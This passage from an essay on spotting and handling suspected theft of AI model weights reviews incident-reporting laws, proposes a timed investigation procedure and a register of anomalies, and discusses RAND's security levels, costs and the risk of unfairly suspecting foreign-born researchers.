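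OpenAI accepted that a hacker had broken in and taken something, and believed he wasn't working for a government. That belief may have been correct, but public accounts don't include the company's reasons for it, and the FBI was better placed to check. Even a hacker who isn't working for a government can sell what he finds to one, as the group behind the 1986 Berkeley intrusion did with the KGB. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked at OpenAI, responded with a memo to the board arguing that the company was doing too little to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets.

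The customer-data test suits a bank or a shop better than an AI developer, whose most valuable secrets are its own rather than its customers'. Under that test, the company would not have had to announce even the theft of all its models.

### Who has to be told?

Laws on advanced AI have since introduced reporting duties, but most of them would not cover a suspected theft of weights. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Theft of weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A spy service that copies a model and studies it quietly may never injure anyone, so the developer might never have to report the theft under this rule. The law also requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights, and it protects employees who report serious dangers.

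New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have gone further than California's law, because it covered theft of weights that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, even if no harm had yet occurred. The 72 hours began once the developer had grounds for a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred. Later amendments brought the definitions close to California's, apparently including the requirement of death or injury. Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which the law firm Morrison Foerster described in July 2026 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028. An auditor might find a suspicion that the company had dropped, but perhaps not until a year later.

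The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, which it also defines by the harm they cause. The code of practice that accompanies the act is voluntary but comes closest to covering a theft. Companies that sign it promise to file an initial report on a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the exfiltration of model weights, within five days. The code also covers some cases in which the company only suspects that its model was involved.

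A deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of a breach doesn't help if the company has persuaded itself that there was none. The European code's five-day deadline might never start for a developer that waited for proof, as SingHealth's incident manager did.

### A procedure that starts with the anomaly

A developer could start timing its response when someone notices an anomaly it can't immediately explain. The times below are illustrative and are meant for an unexplained read of a model's weights.

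| Time since the anomaly | Action |
|---|---|
| 4 hours | Security staff save the relevant logs, find out where the data went, and disconnect the machine if a copy may still be leaving |
| 24 hours | An independent investigator enters the event in a company-wide register and writes down how to test for a compromise |
| 72 hours | The company replaces every credential the event may have exposed, unless the test has made a compromise very unlikely |
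| 7 days | An outside recipient gets the record, whether or not the company has found an explanation |
| 30 days | A board member signs a decision to close the case, extend it or declare a compromise, with an estimate of the probability |

The investigators should not work for whoever runs the system in question. At an AI developer, that means they should not work for the head of infrastructure, and probably not for the head of the research group that was using the weights. Engineers from those teams will have to explain how the system works, because nobody else can, but they should not write the conclusion. Maertens did both for Enigma. Some of the investigators should be people who break into systems for a living.

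A single register of odd events lets someone notice that the fourth of the year has something in common with the first. The most useful entries may be events that somebody has already explained. At Google, an unexplained upload and a badge in use while its owner was abroad would each have had an innocent explanation, but together they would have been harder to excuse. Each entry should record how likely a compromise seemed after the inquiry, so that the next inquiry starts from that estimate. Very few people should be able to read the register, and the company should keep it on a separate network, where a spy like Hanssen couldn't reach it.

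The written test matters most, because it requires investigators to say what a compromised system would look like before they know what they will find. To check whether a model's weights have been stolen, an investigator might write: "If someone has copied the model, at least several hundred gigabytes have left these machines in the past 90 days. We will add up the traffic on every route out. If we have no records for a route, we can't clear it." SK Telecom's staff read only one of six logs. If they had first written down where a successful login would appear, they would have had to open the other five or admit that they hadn't. Besides "compromised" and "cleared", the company also needs a third verdict, "unresolved", for cases where the records are too poor to clear anybody. That would have been the honest result of the FBI's first search for a spy among its own staff in 1987.

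Changing passwords and access keys before anyone is certain of a breach makes sense, as does replacing a cipher that is probably secure, because an undetected compromise does much more damage than an unnecessary change. It is also much easier than replacing a cipher was for the German navy, which had to reach ships at sea. A well-prepared developer can issue new credentials in an afternoon, but one that hasn't practised may find that it can't, as Microsoft did when it stopped changing its signing keys after an outage. The developer should save the evidence first, because an intruder who loses access knows that someone has noticed him. New credentials can protect the next model, as a new Enigma key protected the next day's messages, but they can't recover weights that someone has already copied.

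An outside recipient could be a government agency, a body that several developers share, or an auditor under a duty of secrecy. It would look for the same oddity at more than one company. In 2020, that comparison would have led from the Justice Department's strange server to its supplier. The September advisory recommended sharing evidence in this way because no single company can see a whole distillation campaign, but SecureWorld notes that it did not specify who would organize the sharing or what legal protection companies would have. The US government's AI plan of July 2025 called for a centre where developers could share information about threats, and the White House said in April 2026 that it would pass intelligence about copying campaigns to the companies. Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai see these moves partly as a way to align American companies and officials behind one agenda.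 That possible motive is a reason for the recipient to collect evidence against the popular explanation as carefully as evidence for it.

### RAND's levels and the companies' own policies

Most published guidance is about keeping thieves out. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research organization RAND described 38 ways to attack a developer and five levels of security, each defined by the strongest attacker it should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 2 professionals who spend a few weeks looking for an easy target, level 3 criminal groups and insiders, and level 4 the routine operations of the leading state intelligence services. Level 5 should stop those services' highest-priority operations, for which RAND assumed about a thousand people and up to $1 billion. RAND did not think any developer could reach level 5 without government help.

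RAND's measures include keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access to them, watching for insider threats and hiring outside testers. All of these would make the procedure work better. Fewer copies mean fewer innocent reasons to read one, so an unexplained read becomes stronger evidence of espionage. But a security level can also become an excuse for dismissing evidence, as Dönitz's list of precautions did in September 1941. A security chief who has spent two years reaching level 3 may be slow to suspect a strange login, even though level 3 isn't designed to stop a major intelligence service.

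The companies have been fairly open about this limit. When Anthropic adopted stricter security in May 2025, it said the new standard was not meant to stop sophisticated state attackers, or insiders working for them. Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends security levels that correspond to RAND's and rise with a model's abilities, and OpenAI's framework also ties stronger security to more dangerous abilities. A company that publicly doubts it could stop a state can't consistently dismiss signs of a state attack by citing its good defences. It should start from a higher probability of compromise than a company at level 5 would. These policies describe protections in some detail, but generally include much less about who may decide that an odd event was harmless, and on what evidence.

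### The costs

If 200 unusual reads a year each take six hours to check, one person could do the routine work in 1,200 hours, which is less than a working year. The number could grow quickly as AI agents take on more of the research, since each agent can produce odd events at any hour. CISA advises organizations to record what normal traffic and logins look like, and a developer that did this for its agents would have fewer false alarms to investigate. Without that record, staff would get into the habit of entering the same reassuring explanation in the register 20 times a day.

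Researchers would bear more of the burden of tighter security. Limits on outgoing data make it slower to move a model to another data centre, and disconnecting a machine may interrupt an experiment that has run for weeks. If investigators stop ten innocent experiments for every suspicious one, researchers will start to keep copies of the weights where nobody will interrupt their work. Investigators should therefore be able to disconnect a machine for a few hours on their own authority, but need someone else's agreement to keep it disconnected for days.

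Reporting to outsiders is also risky, because a file of unresolved weaknesses at every leading developer would be one of the most valuable things a spy could steal. Ames and Hanssen both spied from inside agencies that might receive such a file. The recipient needs to know the pattern of an event, but doesn't need the company's passwords, network plans or training methods.

The harm to innocent people would probably fall most heavily on employees born abroad, especially Chinese ones. MacroPolo, an American research group, found that 38 per cent of leading AI researchers at US institutions in 2022 had taken their first degrees in China. Suppose 1,000 people have access to a company's model weights, 380 of them took their first degrees in China, and one of the 1,000 is a spy. Suppose also that each of the 380 is five times as likely to be the spy as each of the others. Even then, each of the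 380 has only a 0.2 per cent chance of being the spy, and there is a 25 per cent chance that the spy is one of the other 620. Investigating all 380 would therefore wrong at least 379 innocent people.

American prosecutors have made this kind of mistake in public. Under the China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022, they charged the MIT engineer Gang Chen with hiding links to China and dropped the case a year later. The FBI's pursuit of the wrong CIA officer shows that people with no foreign background can be wrongly suspected too. Investigators can reduce the risk by starting from what an account did and asking who could have used it. They should also record evidence that clears a suspect, and let a reviewer who hasn't worked on the case decide whether to go on.

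Suspicion can also cause the loss it is meant to prevent. Qian Xuesen helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, lost his security clearance in 1950 over alleged communist ties, and spent five years under partial house arrest. He then left for China and led its missile programme.
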